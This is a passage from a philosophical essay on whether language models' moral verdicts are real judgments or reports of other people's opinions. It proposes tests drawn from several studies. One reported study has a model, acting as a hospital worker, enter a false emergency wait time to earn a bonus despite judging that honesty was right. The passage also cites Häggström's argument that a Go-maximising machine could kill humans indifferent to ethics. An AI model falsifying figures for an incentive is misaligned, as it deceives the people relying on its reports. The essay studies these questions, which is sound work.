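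If a verdict predictor does not judge, its output may be an ascription or neither, and no theory of moral judgment decides which. To speak convincingly as Agnes, a model probably has to represent what devout villagers think. But when it outputs "It's a sin to hang that out today" in her voice, it isn't reporting their opinion. If she would never have said that, the model has played her badly, as an actor might.

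The column for Agnes may not be as separate from the assistant's as the table suggests. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) points out that developers train chatbots to play coherent speakers, so a chatbot is giving a kind of performance when it says what "I" would do. In a boat dilemma, Claude and Gemini offered to sacrifice themselves, while Grok assumed that it would stay aboard. Roles also affect verdicts. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), GPT-4o blamed the narrator of a dilemma more with an assigned persona than without one. On a scale where higher scores mean less blame, its average was 2.72 when it judged from outside, 3.30 when it imagined being the narrator, and 1.82 when it imagined being the narrator's opponent.

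If the assistant is a character too, it is the one the model plays by default, and its verdicts govern what the model does. A model that plays a poisoner may approve of poisoning in the story and still refuse to help a user poison someone. But suppose a company told a model to act as Agnes for a year, answering letters and spending money in her name, and it never booked a delivery on a Sunday. On any theory that ties moral judgment to conduct, this Agnes would have as good a claim to make moral judgments as the assistant does.

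The theories also differ over a machine that isn't moved by moral verdicts. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies to the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who suggested that a superintelligent machine that could reason about ethics would give up a murderous goal. Häggström argues that a machine whose only goal is to win at Go could discover that killing all humans would violate the Ten Commandments, or reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering, and respond, "Yes, but so what, I care about winning Go games".

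An internalist can easily explain that response, because the machine has accepted only a fact about a code or about quantities of pleasure. Ines's reports about the Sabbath don't move her either. Häggström says a machine would be sure to act morally only if three contested claims were all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that knows them must act on them. He doubts that all three are true but doesn't rule it out. The third claim is a much stronger form of internalism than the one Smith and Brink dispute, because it requires action. If it applied to people, Marta's weakness over the burger would refute it.

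The weaker internalism offers little protection against such a machine. Suppose it can predict every human verdict and give the best argument for each without being moved by any of them. An internalist will deny that it has made any moral judgments, but that doesn't make it less dangerous. If Tresan is right that the connection to motivation comes only from how we classify beliefs, then we can use internalism to decide what to call the machine's state, but not to predict what the machine will do.

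### What would count as evidence

One experiment that could help tell these readings apart is to test whether a system departs from its annotators for reasons. Owen could defend his unpopular verdicts, whereas a predictor's minority verdict may just be an error. A predictor's correct answers may also be accidental, as *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) points out, if they come from spurious correlations in the training data.

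Testers can therefore change the reasons in a case and see whether the verdict changes. UAB Reporter (2026), describing the *Nature* paper on the facsimile problem, gives the example of lying to one's spouse, which is usually acceptable when planning a surprise party but no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday. A system's verdict should change with the party but not with the weekday. The researchers also mention models that gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. If a model dissents in only one format, its dissent is not evidence that it has a view of its own.

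Consistent, reasoned dissent would show that the system isn't reporting what those annotators think. But it might be reporting the opinion of another group, such as philosophers whose writing is in its pretraining data, or working out what the annotators' own principles imply. And a system that never dissents may still judge, as Agnes does when she agrees with every villager.

Retraining a predictor on new annotators changes its output, but this doesn't show that the output was about the old annotators, since Agnes would also have had different opinions if she had grown up elsewhere. Telling the same system, without retraining, that people have changed their minds is more informative. On hearing this, Ines would withdraw her remark but Agnes wouldn't. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a related method, rewriting dilemmas so that the narrator claims support,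 for instance that everyone they talked to approved, while the events stay the same.

If the verdict changes, the system may be reporting opinion, treating other people's agreement as evidence, as Tom might, or flattering the narrator. If it stays the same, the system may be judging for itself or reporting the opinion of a larger group than the narrator's friends. A fixed list of acts and verdicts would also be stable, so stability is useful evidence only if the system changes its verdict when the facts of the case change.

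Testers can also compare "most people say" with "I say". A classifier has only one output, so it can't give separate answers. An assistant can give both, and if they differ, its own verdict isn't simply its estimate of majority opinion. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) comes close to this comparison. Its prompts describe someone who witnesses a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Six models answered whether it is right to report the crime, whether people would report it, and whether they themselves would.

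Every model nearly always answered that reporting is right, with a median rate above 90%. The models predicted that people report much less often, and less still when the criminal is close to them. When asked "Do you report it?", the models gave answers that matched their answers about what is right, not their predictions about people. This shows that the models distinguish what people do from what is right. But it doesn't test ascription, because people often fail to do what they judge right, and the models may also predict that most people judge reporting right. Testing that would require the question "Do most people think it is right to report it?", which the models were not asked.

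An assistant's "I say" may differ from its answer about what most people think because developers rewarded some opinions or wrote them into a list of principles. The "I say" may then reproduce the developers' view. If the two answers match, that doesn't show that the assistant was only reporting the majority's opinion, since a person's own opinion is often the same as the majority's.

### Whether the verdict does anything

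Internalists will care most about whether a system's verdicts affect its actions. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, tested this on five small open models, using 248 scenarios in which an incentive favors breaking a rule. Each model judged what a third person ought to do in a scenario and, in a separate conversation, took that person's place and chose an option. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency wait is 38 minutes, and her job depends on a bonus for getting it below 30. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that Dana should enter the true figure. When it took Dana's place, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

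OLMo-3 acted against its own verdict in about one in five of the scenarios that passed a screening, and did so less often when the incentive was removed. This pattern resembles Marta's burger more than Owen's indifference, since a competing consideration seems to outweigh a verdict the model would otherwise have acted on. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also showed a gap between verdict and action, but Tulu 3, which a different developer trained from the same pretrained model, showed no detectable gap. So the way developers train a model after pretraining can affect whether its actions match its verdicts.

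A match doesn't prove that the verdict caused the action, because both could come from the same patterns in the training text. Better evidence is that OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 broke the rule less often when they reasoned about the stakes before acting than when they first did an unrelated task of the same length. But this reasoning also moved OLMo-3 towards following a written rule when doing so would harm someone who wasn't present. That might reflect a judgment that rules matter more, or a habit of deferring to whatever rule the text contains. The scenarios were also short and written by other language models, and an "action" meant choosing a letter, so the results may not show how models behave in real work. Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that the gap between what models say and do widens sharply when they act as autonomous agents.

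A system can also fail to act on a verdict for good reasons. The preprint *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* asked models about harmless acts that most people find repellent. GPT-5 consistently condemned the acts but often helped users who asked for help with them, although it always refused in a comparison case where the user stated a malicious aim. Many people who think an act is wrong would still help an adult do it if it hurt nobody. Alternatively, GPT-5's condemnation may have been a report of what most people think, in which case we would expect it to help. Testers could distinguish these explanations by asking whether the act would still be wrong if nobody minded it.

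We can't tell a judgment from a report by action alone. A cautious hotel might train its booking system to refuse anything that the villagers would call wrong. Its predictions of their verdicts would then guide everything it did, but it would still only be reporting. A system whose verdicts never affected its conduct might still be making moral judgments if Brink is right. The results matter most in combination. If an assistant dissents for reasons, keeps its verdict when told that opinion has changed, and acts on it even when this sets back its other goals, there is nothing left for the inverted-commas reading to explain. Keshet could still say that the assistant only behaves as if it were committed, but he would need to say what further evidence would count.

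### Predictors trained on predictors

Developers increasingly use models' outputs in place of human labels, so one predictor may learn from another. Suppose one learned from the villagers in 2020, a second from the first's outputs, and a third from the second's. If these predictors ascribe verdicts at all, the third ascribes them to the villagers, who judged for themselves, and it can be right or wrong about them. If the village has since stopped caring about Sundays, the third predictor will merely be out of date, which is the freezing of opinion that Sparks feared.

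The regress Lenman described arises when the chain closes on itself. For example, three predictors might each train only on the labels the other two produce, so that each does best by matching the average of the other two. If they start by giving "Sunday washing is wrong" probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, they give 0.45, 0.55 and 0.8 after one round of training, and after many rounds all three settle at 0.6, the average of their starting values. Had they started at 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, they would have settled at 0.2.

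Any shared probability would satisfy all three, so their agreement on 0.6 reflects only where they began and is not evidence about the washing or anybody's present opinion.

With a few human labels, the predictors' outputs can again be right or wrong about what somebody thinks. Suppose each predictor gets one label in every hundred from the villagers, 70% of whom say "wrong", and the other 99 from the other two predictors. All three can then settle only at a probability of 0.7. Each round closes only 1% of the gap between their average and 0.7, so closing half of it takes about 69 rounds.

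The regress doesn't show that the judge must be human. If an expressivist is right to credit the assistant with attitudes of its own, a predictor that learned from the assistant would have the assistant's opinion to report, even if no person shared it.
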